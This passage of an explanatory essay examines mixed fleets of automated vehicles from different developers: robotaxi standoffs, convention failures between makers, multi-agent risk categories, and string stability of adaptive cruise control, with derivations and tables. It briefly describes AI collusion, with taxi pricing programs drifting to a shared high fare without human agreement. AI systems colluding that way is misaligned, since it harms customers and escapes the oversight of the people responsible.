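# Mixed fleets of automated vehicles and what they show about AI agents from different developers

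## Who shares the road, and what has to be judged

In mixed traffic, human drivers share the road with automated vehicles, possibly of several makes. In October 2026, pedestrians in Austin, Texas, filmed three driverless taxis, one each from Waymo, Zoox and Tesla, blocking one another on a street. *First Robotaxi Triell* (Herger, 2026) called it the first three-way showdown on film.

The scene raises the question of whether a group of agents can misbehave when each of them passes its own tests. This question applies well beyond taxis. An agent here is anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them, such as a car, a human driver or a computer program. Misbehaviour means a bad result that the group produces and that a test of any single member would miss, such as a jam, a standoff or a burden on somebody else.

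The Texas rules illustrate what it means for a company to pass its own tests. Since 28 May 2026, a company that runs automated vehicles commercially must hold an active state authorisation, according to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (TxDMV, 2026). *Texas DMV launches authorization system for automated commercial vehicles* (FOX 26 Houston, 2026) lists conditions that include compliance with traffic law, a recording device on board, and the ability to reach a "minimal risk condition" (roughly, to come to a safe stop) if the system fails. These conditions are sensible, but a company can show that it meets them using only its own cars, so a Waymo that meets them all may still have no workable way to get past a Zoox.

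Research on automated driving has a similar gap. Di and Shi (2020), in *A Survey on Autonomous Vehicle Control in the Era of Mixed-Autonomy*, describe two communities that study the same cars with different aims. Robotics researchers start from the vehicle and look for the best way for it to drive among people. Transport researchers start from the whole road and look at congestion, delay, safety and emissions. When Di and Shi wrote, it was not known how the roboticists' designs affect traffic as a whole. The companies that build automated vehicles are also unwilling to reveal how they program them, so academics in both communities have to assume how the cars drive or infer it by watching them.

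### Three levels at which vehicles differ

Texas law reserves the word "automated" for vehicles whose system can do the whole driving task without human supervision, according to the City of Austin's *Autonomous Vehicles* page. Traffic researchers use the word more loosely, and many of the studies that Di and Shi survey equate an automated vehicle with a car that has driver assistance. The looser sense is more useful for judging mixed fleets, so here an automated vehicle is one whose software controls at least its speed and following distance. This definition includes both family cars with cruise control and driverless taxis, so for any finding it matters which of the two the researchers studied.

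Every such vehicle has a driving policy, the rule or trained model that turns what the vehicle senses into what it does. Di and Shi write it as a mapping,

φ: s → a,

where s is the state of the traffic as the vehicle observes it (its own speed, say, and the gap and speed of the car in front) and a is the action, meaning acceleration and steering angle. The mapping can be a short formula or a large neural network. For a traffic researcher, what makes two vehicles different is a different φ, whatever the badge on the bonnet.

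Policies can differ at three levels. The lowest is following, which means controlling speed and the gap to the vehicle ahead. The common system is adaptive cruise control (ACC), which holds a set speed and a set gap using only the car's own sensors. The carmaker programs it, often with a parts supplier, and the driver picks the settings. It acts continuously and corrects quickly. Models of automated vehicles in Di and Shi's survey typically assume a reaction time of about half a second.

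The next level of judgment above following is right of way, or who goes first at a junction, a merge or a narrow street. The human still decides this in a car with ACC, but in a driverless taxi the developer's software decides it, usually within a few seconds. The developer may not be the firm that built the car. Axios' *Mobility's new Big Three* describes Waymo as supplying a "driver", a package of hardware and software that it adds to other manufacturers' cars, while partners do most of the cleaning and maintenance.

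Route choice is the slowest level. A route takes minutes to drive, and its effects on other people's journeys can take days to settle as they change their habits. Most drivers choose their own route or follow a navigation app. With fleet routing, one operator chooses for many vehicles. For taxis, someone must also decide which car goes to which rider, and that may be another company. Axios reports that Uber matches riders with vehicles and is signing up many developers to supply the vehicles.

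(Di and Shi cut driving up a little differently, into operational control of pedals and brakes, tactical choices about lanes, and strategic choices about routes. Right of way deserves a level of its own in a mixture, since that is where driverless taxis get stuck.)

The levels also differ in how much there is to study. Axios reported that Tesla's driver-assistance package, which a human must supervise, had 1.1 million subscribers in April 2026. A month later, Bloomberg's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo's* (2026) found 42 Tesla robotaxis on the Texas register. Outside researchers can buy cars with cruise control, fit them with instruments and drive them in a line, but they can't do this with driverless taxis. Evidence about right of way therefore relies much more on simulation, incident reports and videos from passers-by.

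### Copies, strangers and conventions

Suppose two cars meet head-on in a lane where they can pass only if both pull over to the same side, each to its own right or each to its own left. Developer A has programmed its cars to pull right, and developer B has programmed its cars to pull left. Score a meeting 1 if the cars get past each other and 0 if they block:

| | meets a car from A | meets a car from B |
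|---|---|---|
| **car from A** | 1 | 0 |
| **car from B** | 0 | 1 |

Both developers here get a perfect score in self-play, which tests an agent with copies of itself, and zero in cross-play, which tests it with agents that others have trained. Neither developer could find a mistake through self-play. Pulling right is a convention, meaning one of several workable rules that works only if everyone follows the same one. Countries that drive on the left do just as well as countries that drive on the right, but problems arise where the two kinds of country share a border.

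The size of the problem depends on the mix of cars. If a share p of the cars comes from A and the rest from B, and cars meet at random, the share of meetings that go wrong is 2p(1 − p). This is zero when all the cars come from one developer and peaks at one half when the two fleets are equal in size. When a new developer has only a few cars, failures are so rare that they barely show in the statistics, but they become more common as its fleet grows toward the size of the other.

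Real cars can try the other side when the first attempt fails, but the example still resembles the real problem. Herger remarks that developers trained robotaxis to handle erratic human drivers, and that the cars now also meet other robotaxis, which are erratic in a different way. A good self-play score isn't guaranteed either. InsideEVs' *Causing “Waymo” Problems Than Necessary!* describes three Waymos at a standstill on a steep, narrow street in San Francisco after two of them had touched. All three came from one developer, so putting a single make on every road would not by itself prevent standoffs.

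In the passing lane, the two cars have the same goal, and either side will do as long as both choose the same one. If one car instead has to reverse fifty metres to let the other through, their goals partly conflict. The passengers in both cars would still prefer any solution to a standoff, but each group gets home sooner if the *other* car reverses. This calls for a different remedy. When goals agree, somebody can publish a rule and expect developers to keep it, because breaking it gains them nothing. When goals partly conflict, a car that always reverses gives developers a reason to program other cars never to reverse. A polite machine can be very predictable, which leaves it open to exploitation, where another agent gains at its expense by relying on its predictable response.

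### Three ways for a group to fail

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, sort the failures of groups of AI agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, as when one car pulls right and the other left. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate, as when two rival taxis each hold their ground on a narrow street. In collusion, the agents do cooperate, but nobody else wants them to. Markets are the standard setting for collusion. For example, two taxi operators would be colluding in this sense if their pricing programs drifted up to the same high fare without any human agreeing to it.

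The categories are easier to define than to apply. Whether the Austin standoff was miscoordination or conflict depends on what each developer had set its software to achieve, which a video does not show. A stop-and-go wave on a motorway fits even less well, because every car in it is holding its gap as its maker intended and no two cars are in conflict. Hammond and colleagues place such cases outside the three failures, in a list of seven risk factors that can lead to failure whatever the agents' incentives. One of these, "destabilising dynamics", covers feedback loops among systems that respond to one another.

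Hammond and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that better individual agents would solve these problems. Agents that serve their own users faithfully can still conflict if the users' interests diverge, and errors small enough to accept in one system can compound as they spread through a network. They also criticize developers for building and testing AI systems in isolation even though the systems will soon interact. Current testing involves plenty of self-play but very little cross-play.

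### How far robotaxi fleets overlap

In Austin, automated fleets from different companies overlap enough to cause jams. The City of Austin lists Tesla, Waymo and Zoox as deployed, Avride and Volkswagen's ADMT as testing, and Hyundai's Motional as mapping the streets. A Chinese report on a standoff between a Cybercab, a Zoox and a Waymo, 快科技's *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), dates Waymo's paid rides in the city to March 2025 and Zoox's arrival to March 2026. Tesla started a modest service there in the summer of 2025, with safety monitors in the cars, and added the Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals, in September 2026 (Aldis, *Tesla launches Cybercab in Austin*, 2026). According to 快科技, cars from the three companies cannot communicate with one another in any form, so each has to rely on its own sensors.

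At least two other American cities have driverless taxis from more than one company. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that Waymo put vehicles into Dallas early in 2026. Tesla's robotaxis have run there around the clock with nobody in the driver's seat since 11 November. San Francisco has both Waymo and Zoox. FOX 7 Austin's *'Zoox' self-driving cars to roll out in Austin* reports that Zoox is already there and in Las Vegas, with Miami to follow.

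Waymo is still by far the most widespread. Holt (2026), in *Waymo robotaxi rides are now open to the public*, counted 14 cities at the start of September, and Lambert (2026), in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, reported further growth in late October, including in Los Angeles and the Bay Area. Tesla drove more miles than Waymo in Austin for one week that month, but Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, points out that Waymo was driving seven times as many nationally.

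The Texas register shows how quickly the balance between companies can shift. In late May it held 577 Waymos and 42 Teslas. By 17 November, according to IT之家's *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026), it held 1,321 Waymos and 1,507 Teslas. By the formula 2p(1 − p), the share of meetings between cars from different companies rose from about 13% in May to almost exactly 50% in November, the maximum for two companies. This is only a rough guide, because registered cars may not be carrying passengers yet and cars in Houston do not meet cars in Austin.

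More makes of automated vehicles are coming. The Texas Department of Public Safety's page *Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives emergency crews instructions from 16 companies, including developers of driverless trucks.

### Language-model agents

A language-model agent is a large language model, like those behind ChatGPT or Claude, that acts through tools or messages for a user or an organisation. It might book travel, change a company's code or answer the company's suppliers. Agents from different developers can meet when the people or organisations they act for deal with one another. For example, a buyer's agent might write to a seller's agent, or one firm's model might review code that another firm's model wrote. In 2025 Hammond and colleagues called groups of advanced agents "still relatively rare", but cited agents that already trade million-dollar assets and others that recommend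 actions to military commanders. They expected large populations of personal assistants to follow.

Such meetings are harder to count than robotaxis, which have number plates and entries in a state register. An agent that works through somebody's email account can look just like that person to whoever receives the emails. Researchers can still test such meetings directly, and one of the case studies by Hammond and colleagues is a driving task with two language models.

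### From one vehicle to a mixture

Judging a mixture of vehicles sensibly starts with measuring how a single vehicle of each make passes on a disturbance from the car in front. These measurements make it possible to predict how a string of different vehicles will behave, and then to examine whether a few well-controlled cars can calm the waves that the others produce. If they cannot do enough on their own, the makers may have to agree on a shared protocol that lets cars signal their next moves to one another. Right of way needs separate tests, because a car that follows smoothly may still get stuck in a narrow street. A test for exploitation comes next, because a car may avoid getting stuck only by always giving way. The last road tests cover fleets, since a central router can serve its own passengers well while leaving everybody else worse off. The same checks can then be repeated one at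 a time with language-model agents, to find out which of them still make sense when the agents exchange messages without sharing a road.

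## Measuring how one automated vehicle passes on a disturbance

Traffic jams can form on a road with no accident, roadworks or junction. Sugiyama, Fukui and colleagues demonstrated this with human drivers in *Traffic jams without bottlenecks* (2008). They put 22 cars on a flat circular track 230 metres round and asked the drivers to follow the car ahead safely while trying to hold about 30 km/h. At first the cars circulated evenly. Then small differences in the gaps appeared and grew, and after three minutes five cars were stationary in a jam. Outside the jam, cars drove at about 40 km/h. The jam moved backward round the track at roughly 20 km/h, as jams do on real motorways.

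The track had no bottleneck, so the jam must have come from the way the drivers followed one another. When one driver slows slightly, the driver behind responds a moment later, and the gap between them shrinks in the meantime. People accept a shorter gap at a lower speed, but if the gap shrinks by more than that, the follower has to drop below the leader's speed for a while to widen it again. The third driver then sees a bigger drop in speed than the second driver saw, responds late to that, and brakes harder still. Far enough back, a driver stops. Cars then leave the front of the jam while others arrive at the back, so the jam travels backward.

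Crowding makes this more likely but may not be enough to cause it. Tadaki, Kikuchi and colleagues (2013), in *Phase transition in traffic jam experiment on a circuit*, repeated the test on a 314-metre ring inside a baseball stadium, with between 10 and 40 cars of the same model. On the second day, traffic flowed freely with 25 cars and jammed with 28 or more. On the first day, however, the drivers were extremely cautious, and their speeds did not fluctuate more as the ring filled up, even with 40 cars. Tadaki and colleagues left those crowded first-day sessions out of their main analysis, but those results suggest that how drivers follow the car ahead matters as well as the density.

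### The gain of a car with cruise control

Adaptive cruise control replaces a driver's style of following with a formula, so it is possible to calculate whether a dip in speed will grow. Carmakers keep their formulas secret, but a simple law reproduces the following behaviour of commercial systems well, according to Shang and Wang (2026), in *A unified dynamical modeling framework for cruise control and adaptive cruise control*:

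acceleration = k_s(s − s0 − T·v) + k_v(v_lead − v).

Here s is the gap to the car ahead in metres, v is the car's own speed, v_lead is the speed of the car ahead, and s0 is the gap at standstill. T is the time gap, the number of seconds a vehicle needs to cover the distance to the vehicle ahead, which in this law means the distance beyond s0. The car therefore aims for a gap of s0 + T·v. The constant k_s sets how strongly it corrects an error in the gap, and k_v how strongly it corrects a difference in speed. With k_s = 0.2 and k_v = 0.4, a car that is 5 metres too far back and 1 m/s slower than the car ahead accelerates at 0.2 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.4 m/s².

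When the leader's speed rises and falls gently around a steady value, the follower's speed settles into a swing of the same frequency but usually of a different size. The follower's gain is the size of its swing divided by the size of the leader's. The frequency, written ω, is in radians per second, so a swing that repeats every P seconds has ω = 2π/P.

To find the gain, write V, V_lead and S for the small deviations of the two speeds and the gap from their steady values. For a smooth swing, taking the rate of change amounts to multiplying by jω, where j is the square root of −1. The gap changes at a rate equal to the difference in speed, and the follower's speed changes as the law dictates:

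jω·S = V_lead − V

jω·V = k_s(S − T·V) + k_v(V_lead − V).

The constant s0 has dropped out, so it has no effect on what follows. Substituting S from the upper equation into the lower one and collecting terms gives V/V_lead, the gain:

|G(jω)| = |k_s + jωk_v| / |k_s − ω² + jω(k_v + k_s·T)|.

A line of identical cars is string stable, meaning that a speed disturbance does not grow as it passes back along the line, if this gain is at most 1 at every frequency. Squaring the top and bottom turns that requirement into

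k_s² + ω²k_v² ≤ (k_s − ω²)² + ω²(k_v + k_s·T)².

After multiplying out, k_s² and ω²k_v² cancel. Dividing what is left by ω² gives 2k_s ≤ ω² + k_s²·T² + 2k_s·k_v·T. The right-hand side is smallest when ω is close to zero, so very slow swings are the hardest case, and a car that copes with them copes with everything. Setting ω to zero and dividing by k_s leaves

k_s·T² + 2k_v·T ≥ 2.

*Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux, 2025) gives a general condition for any smooth car-following law, and this is its form for the law above. The left-hand side works as a score with a pass mark of 2. Stronger corrections and a longer time gap both raise the score.

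For example, Car A has k_s = 0.2, k_v = 0.4 and T = 1.2 seconds. It scores 0.2 × 1.2² + 2 × 0.4 × 1.2 = 1.25 and fails. Car B has k_s = 0.3, k_v = 0.5 and T = 1.5 seconds. It scores 2.18 and passes.

Hardly any passenger would notice car A's failure, because its gain peaks at 1.06, which makes a change in speed only 6% larger. That peak occurs for swings lasting about 24 seconds. A line of twelve such cars would double a swing of that length, because 1.06 multiplied by itself twelve times is about 2. Twelve copies of car B would cut the same swing by about a third.

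Car A would also do well in an obvious solo test, in which it follows a leader at constant speed and is nudged out of position. It settles back to the right gap. Korbmacher and colleagues call this local stability, and for this law it requires only positive constants. String stability is a stricter requirement, and a maker cannot check it by watching one car behind a steady leader.

### What delay does to the condition

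The law so far assumes that the car knows the gap instantly and gets the acceleration it asks for. Real radar needs time to take readings and software needs time to filter out the noise. Suppose the car works with the gap and the leader's speed as they were τ seconds ago, while it knows its own speed at once. The same derivation then gives

k_s·T² + 2k_v·T − 2τ(k_v + k_s·T) ≥ 2.

Delay always lowers the score. Car B loses 1.9 points per second of delay, so a delay of 0.09 seconds eliminates its margin. In *Stability Issues in Adaptive Cruise Control System and Traffic Implication*, Donà, Mattas and colleagues simulated cruise control for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, using sensing delays of 0.75 to 1.5 seconds drawn from studies of real cars. Even the shortest of these delays would lower car B's score to 0.75. With delay, stronger corrections don't always raise the score.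 A higher k_v raises it only if T is longer than τ, and a higher k_s only if T is more than twice τ.

The engine and brakes add their own lag, because acceleration takes time to build up after the command. This matters less for car B. The lag doesn't change the condition for very slow swings, but it raises the gain for quicker ones. Without any sensing delay, car B would stay string stable with a lag of up to about 0.7 seconds, which is longer than the 0.2 to 0.5 seconds Donà and colleagues assumed.

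### Seven models from 2018

*Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?* (Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues, 2019) reports tests of seven 2018 models on sale to the public in the United States. The cars came from two unnamed makes and ranged from a compact sedan to a full-size SUV, and the tests covered more than 1,200 miles of driving. In the basic test, a lead car drove a set pattern of speeds and the test car followed with its adaptive cruise control on, at either its shortest or its longest gap setting. Some patterns stepped up and down between 35 and 75 mph, holding each speed for a minute. Others alternated between 55 mph and a speed 6 or 10 mph lower, or dipped by up to 20 mph for five seconds. Satellite receivers on both cars logged speed and position.

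The researchers could not read the cars' software, so they assumed it followed the law above with a sensing delay. A search program then found the values of k_s, k_v, T, s0 and the delay that brought the simulated car's speed closest to the recorded speed. They fitted these values on a quarter of the alternating-speed data and checked them against the rest. The simulated speeds were usually within half a metre per second of the recorded ones.

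All seven models were string unstable at both gap settings. Leaving out the delay makes the cars look more stable, but the fitted values still give failing scores, between 0.30 and 0.89. The table compares cars A and B with the best and worst of these models and with the sedan that Gunter and colleagues later tested in a line.

| | k_s | k_v | T (seconds) | score without delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
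| **car A (invented)** | 0.20 | 0.40 | 1.20 | 1.25 |
| **car B (invented)** | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 2.18 |
| **full-size sedan, shortest gap** | 0.052 | 0.338 | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| **full-size sedan, longest gap** | 0.012 | 0.167 | 2.05 | 0.74 |
| **compact SUV from make 1, longest gap (best)** | 0.022 | 0.221 | 1.85 | 0.89 |
| **full-size SUV, shortest gap (worst)** | 0.070 | 0.253 | 0.55 | 0.30 |

The sedan's longest gap is two and a half times its shortest, but the longer gap helps only a little because the fitted corrections get much weaker at the same time. If the sedan had kept its k_s and k_v values from the shortest gap, it would have scored 1.61 at the longest. In all seven models, k_v was lower at the longest setting than at the shortest.

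A verdict from a fitted formula could be an artefact of the formula, so Gunter and colleagues also ran a platoon, a line of vehicles that follow one another closely under automatic control. Seven of the full-size sedans, all at the shortest setting, followed a computer-controlled leader at 50 mph. The leader slowed to 44 mph. Each sedan braked harder than the one in front, and the seventh fell below 25 mph, the speed at which its cruise control switches off and hands the car back to the driver. A disturbance of 6 mph had grown to 25 mph, which works out at about 23% per car. (Korbmacher and colleagues give the final figure as 19 mph, but that is how much the disturbance grew.)

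In a simulation of the same run with the fitted values, the last car slowed only to about 33 mph, so the formula understated the slowdown.

Cars classed as "string unstable" can behave very differently. When Gunter and colleagues simulated lines of each model with the same initial dip in speed, mid-size SUVs at their shortest following setting had trouble in any line longer than four vehicles, while a line of 15 hybrid hatchbacks got through without any car's cruise control switching off. They cautioned that these systems might still amplify disturbances less than human drivers do, a comparison they had not tested.

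### Whether newer cars do better

Other teams found the same fault in other makes. Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental diagrams of commercial adaptive cruise control*, gathered experiments from around the world. They report that the Joint Research Centre tested more than 20 models, in lines of two to ten cars, and found every system unstable in every disturbance. The cars took between 0.6 and 3.7 seconds to respond. Raju, Schakel and colleagues (2022), in *Car-Following Properties of a Commercial Adaptive Cruise Control System*, drove two Nissan Leafs on Dutch roads in May 2021 and likewise measured response times similar to those of people, even though a computer may calculate faster than a driver.

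In more recent road tests, in November 2023, Donà and colleagues drove three cars with then state-of-the-art Level 2 systems for about 3,000 kilometres in Germany. These systems control both speed and steering while the driver supervises. One of the cars never held a constant speed behind a leader that did. Its speed rose and fell by about 0.9 m/s every 27 seconds. This is a more basic fault than string instability, because nothing in front of the car was disturbing it. A car that obeyed the simple law without delay could not keep oscillating like this, because any swing in its speed would die out. Another car that followed this one failed to damp the oscillation.

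*Experimental investigation of the multianticipation mechanism* (2024), also from the Joint Research Centre, describes a commercial car whose radar-based system responds to the vehicle ahead of its leader as well as to the leader. This earlier warning should in principle help against waves. String stability improved by only about 10%, but the shortest time to collision doubled, and the researchers concluded that the maker had designed the feature mainly for safety.

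There is no good evidence that production systems from 2024 to 2026 are string stable, and little direct evidence that they are unstable. In August 2026 Shang and Wang still described commercial cruise control as string unstable, but the experiments they cite were published between 2020 and 2022. The data needed for a better answer may already exist. *On-Road Testing to Characterize Speed-Following Behavior in Production Automated Vehicles* (2024) describes thousands of hours of recordings from a Tesla Model 3 on Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, which researchers collected to study energy use. Until somebody publishes gains for current models, it would be unwise to assume that a newer car passes on less of a disturbance than an older one.

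### What a fitted formula leaves out

The score treats each car as having one fixed set of values, but real cars change their behaviour with the situation. Li and colleagues tested four models and found that the response depended on the gap setting, the speed and the leader's manoeuvre. They also cite an experiment with two Lincolns in which the best-fitting values differed between speed ranges. A score from motorway speeds may therefore be a poor predictor of how the same car behaves in slow traffic.

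The size of the disturbance matters too. In a linear law, a dip twice as deep produces a response exactly twice as large, and speeding up mirrors slowing down. Gunter and colleagues' hybrid lacked this symmetry because it braked well but accelerated weakly. With the hybrid at its shortest setting, the simulated gap in the sudden-dip test was off by 9.5 metres. Their search capped the sensing delay at one second, and several fitted delays were just under the cap, so the real delays may have been longer.

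A finding that a car is unstable is more trustworthy when a stable formula would fit the same data much worse. Stern, Gunter and Work, in *Modeling and assessing adaptive cruise control stability*, checked this for a 2015 electric sedan by fitting the formula twice, once freely and once with the requirement that the result be string stable. At the shortest gap setting, the stable version fitted 26% worse, which is fairly strong evidence against it. At the longest setting it fitted only 7% worse, so the data hardly rule out a stable car. The Joint Research Centre's data on long gaps are also ambiguous. Li and colleagues report instability in every disturbance, while Korbmacher and colleagues cite an analysis in which longer gaps promoted stability.

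Shang and Wang point out that a formula for following alone also leaves out the switch a car makes from following to holding its set speed when the road ahead is clear enough. They built a model that blends the two modes and varied the gap at which the car switches. In simulation, a smaller switching gap cut variations in speed by up to 39.7% compared with a typical commercial setting, with no change to the rule for following. They conclude that the large switching gap in today's cars is a likely cause of their bad effect on traffic, but no road test has confirmed this yet.

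Learned controllers may not fit the formula at all. Li and colleagues note that a system trained on driving data or by trial and error need not contain an explicit target gap. The gain can still be measured by having the car follow a leader through speed swings of several sizes and frequencies and comparing the two cars' speeds. Testers can also measure how a disturbance grows along a line of copies of the car. Both measurements take more track time than fitting five numbers, but they don't require guessing how the software works.

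### Why makers might accept instability

Korbmacher and colleagues think so many cars fail this simple, well-known condition because makers put the comfort of their own passengers first. A car that responded promptly to every small fluctuation in its radar readings would be unpleasant to ride in. Filtering the readings and softening the corrections makes the ride smoother, but the filter adds delay and the softer corrections lower the score. The fitted cars are consistent with this explanation, since their values of k_s are a third of car A's or less.

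A longer time gap would make up for soft corrections, but other drivers may cut in. Raju and colleagues had planned to test the Leaf's longest setting, about 2.2 seconds, and gave up because this kept happening. Longer gaps also reduce the capacity of a lane. Without any delay, car A would pass if its time gap rose from 1.2 to 1.74 seconds. At 30 m/s, allowing 7 metres for each car and its standstill gap, that would cut capacity from about 2,500 vehicles an hour to about 1,800. Li and colleagues calculated capacities above 3,500 for some real systems at their shortest setting. However, changes in speed would travel back through such traffic at about 100 km/h, five times as fast as the jam on Sugiyama and colleagues' ring, and human drivers are not used to that.

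Buyers also have little reason to complain. Donà and colleagues estimated that the oscillation they found raised the car's own fuel consumption by about 1%, which its owner could barely measure. Most of the harm falls on the drivers behind, who didn't choose the car. Donà and colleagues therefore want regulation to cover driver assistance as well as driverless cars. When they wrote, a United Nations working group was already drafting rules for driver assistance.

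## Predicting what a string of different vehicles will do

A lane of real traffic is unlikely to contain twelve cars of the same model. It might hold a car A, three car Bs, a van with a human driver and then another car A, and nobody can test every such line on a track. For small changes in speed, however, researchers can predict how a line will respond by multiplying the gains of its vehicles.

### Multiplying the gains

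Suppose the leader's speed swings by 1 m/s either side of its average. If the second car has a gain of 1.06 at that frequency, its speed swings by 1.06 m/s. The third car responds only to the second, so with a gain of 0.97 its speed swings by 0.97 × 1.06 = 1.03 m/s. For a string of n followers,

|G_string(jω)| = |G₁(jω)| × |G₂(jω)| × … × |G_n(jω)|.

Monteil, Bouroche and Leith (2019) derive this rule in *L2 and L∞ stability analysis of heterogeneous traffic* for any mixture of vehicles in which each responds only to the one directly in front. All the gains must be for the same frequency. Multiplying each car's largest gain would usually overstate the growth, because different cars' gains peak at different frequencies.

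Take cars A and B from the single-vehicle calculation, and a swing of 0.25 rad/s, which repeats every 25 seconds. Car A's gain is

√[(0.2² + 0.25² × 0.4²) / ((0.2 − 0.25²)² + 0.25² × 0.64²)] = √(0.05000 / 0.04451) = 1.0599,

where 0.64 is k_v + k_s·T. The same sum for car B gives √(0.10563 / 0.11281) = 0.9676. Ten A cars in a row therefore amplify the swing by 1.0599¹⁰, or about 1.8. To find how many B cars cancel one A car, solve 1.0599 × 0.9676^m = 1. Taking logarithms gives m = 0.0582 / 0.0329, or just under 1.8.

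The slower the swings, the more B cars it takes to cancel one A car. As ω approaches zero, both gains approach 1, and the logarithm of the gain approaches −ω²(score − 2)/(2k_s), where the score is the one with a pass mark of 2. This is +1.88ω² for car A and −0.29ω² for car B, so in the limit it takes about 6.4 B cars to cancel one A car.

| swing repeats every | gain of A | gain of B | ten A cars | B cars needed per A |
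|---|---|---|---|---|
| **18 seconds** | 1.030 | 0.921 | 1.34 | 0.4 |
| **25 seconds** | 1.060 | 0.968 | 1.79 | 1.8 |
| **63 seconds** | 1.017 | 0.997 | 1.19 | 5.1 |
| **126 seconds** | 1.005 | 0.999 | 1.05 | 6.1 |

Slow swings are the hardest to cancel, but they grow the least. Ten A cars enlarge a two-minute swing by only 5%. A string of ten A cars and twenty B cars would shrink a 25-second swing by 7% but enlarge a one-minute swing by 11%. Strictly speaking, that makes the string unstable, although most of its drivers would be better off than in a string of A cars alone.

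Car A also damps any swing with a period shorter than about 16 seconds. This is why an unstable string can still calm some disturbances. Gunter, Janssen and colleagues found this calming effect when they simulated moderately long strings of a 2015 electric car in *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*.

By the product rule, if every car's gain is at most 1 at every frequency, the string's gain is too, whichever makers the cars come from. So in linear theory, a mixed string can amplify a swing only if at least one of its cars would also amplify it in a string of copies. This differs from the passing-lane example, where two developers' cars worked perfectly with copies of themselves but failed with each other.

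### Stable from head to tail

The rule also allows a string to be stable even if some of its vehicles are not. Monteil and colleagues therefore distinguish strict from weak string stability. A string is strictly stable if no vehicle's disturbance is larger than that of the vehicle directly ahead. It is weakly stable between two chosen vehicles if the disturbance at the rear one is no larger than at the front one, whatever happens in between. Engineers often call this head-to-tail stability when the two vehicles are the first and last in the string.

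Monteil and colleagues give an example with realistic values, in which a conventional car follows a leader and an automated car follows the conventional one. The conventional car's gain peaks at 1.06. The automated car's gain never exceeds 1, and neither does the product of the two. In the cruise-control law used for cars A and B, this example corresponds to a time gap of 0.8 seconds for the conventional car and 2.6 seconds for the automated one. For a 31-second swing, their gains are about 1.06 and 0.86, which multiply to 0.91, so the driver behind the automated car gets a smoother ride than the driver in front of it.

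Whether a string counts as weakly stable depends on where it ends. Ten A cars followed by eighteen B cars have a combined gain of 0.99 at 25 seconds. If one more A car joins at the back, the gain becomes 1.05.

### What the theory proves and what it assumes

Montanino and Punzo (2021), in *On string stability of a mixed and heterogeneous traffic flow*, object that most earlier work treated the human drivers in mixed traffic as identical. Researchers who allowed for differences relied on a condition published by Ward in 2009, which gives only a yes or no answer. Montanino and Punzo prove that this condition is neither necessary nor sufficient for strings of finite length. They recommend calculating the gain of the whole string instead, and they derive a sufficient condition for instability from the frequency at which an unstable vehicle amplifies disturbances most. Because the exact mix of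 cars isn't known in advance, they also treat the cars' settings as random, which gives a probability distribution for the string's stability.

Montanino, Monteil and Punzo (2021) report in *From homogeneous to heterogeneous traffic flows* that differences between drivers and vehicles make strings more unstable on average, but that among unstable strings, those made of identical vehicles are much more unstable. The product rule may explain the second finding. Identical cars all amplify disturbances most at the same frequency, so their largest gains multiply together, whereas in a mixed string the peaks fall at different frequencies.

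To simplify the theory, Monteil and colleagues assume that disturbances are small, that there is no delay, and that each vehicle responds only to its leader. The last assumption is false for the commercial car that the Joint Research Centre found to be tracking two vehicles ahead. Leaving out delay tends to make the results too optimistic. In the model in *Leveraging vehicle connectivity and autonomy to stabilize flow in mixed traffic conditions* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2020), one automated car could stabilise fewer human drivers once the drivers had reaction times and differed from one another.

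A gain describes a car's response to an endless smooth swing, but real drivers often brake once. A gain of at most 1 guarantees that the total energy of a disturbance doesn't grow, but its peak, such as the deepest point of a dip in speed, still can. Monteil and colleagues show that the two measures agree when a car's response to a sudden change doesn't oscillate, which for the cruise-control law requires (k_v + k_s·T)² ≥ 4k_s. Car B does not meet this condition, because the left side is 0.90 and the right side is 1.20. If its leader slows by 10 km/h and stays at the new speed, car B briefly slows by 10.15 km/h (and car A by 10.8). The effect is small for one car, but it shows that a car can pass the frequency test and still deepen a dip. Montanino and colleagues consider the peak the better measure for safety.

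The peak can be misleading in short strings, though. Monteil and colleagues simulated an unstable string whose first vehicle braked at 1 m/s² for five seconds. The largest deviation in speed shrank over the first few vehicles and then grew. Someone who tested only three or four cars might have concluded that the string was stable.

In a mixed string, gap errors need to be checked separately from speed errors. Wang (2018), in *Infrastructure assisted adaptive driving to stabilise heterogeneous vehicle strings*, points out that the two lead to the same stability condition only when all the vehicles are alike. For example, behind a leader whose speed swings by 1 m/s every 25 seconds, car A's gap strays from its target by about 0.6 metres and car B's by about 0.2 metres. So wherever an A car follows a B car, the gap error roughly triples, even though the B car has reduced the swing in speed.

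### When order matters

Multiplication gives the same answer in any order, so rearranging the cars in a linear string changes the size of the swings in the middle but not at the last car. With ten A cars in front of eighteen B cars, a 25-second swing grows to 1.79 times the leader's and then shrinks to 0.99 times. With the B cars in front, it shrinks to 0.55 times the leader's and then grows back to 0.99, so no follower swings more than the leader. If the A cars are spread evenly among the B cars, the largest swing is only 6% larger than the leader's.

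On a real road, a large speed swing in the middle of the string can also change the result at the tail. Suppose that traffic averages 32 mph, the leader's speed swings by 6 mph either way, and cruise control switches off below 25 mph, as it did in the sedans that Gunter and colleagues drove in a line. With the A cars in front, the third one slows to 24.9 mph and its driver has to take over. The calculation did not include that driver, who may amplify the swing more or less than car A's cruise control would. With the B cars in front, no car falls below 26 mph and the calculation still holds.

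Similarly, cruise control brakes only up to a certain strength, so a B car that receives an already enlarged wave may be unable to brake hard enough to match it. The gap then closes until the driver or the emergency braking intervenes. A car that brakes well but accelerates weakly, like the hybrid in Gunter and colleagues' tests, delays the cars behind it, so it causes much more delay at the front of the string than at the back.

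### Ten cars on a Hungarian proving ground

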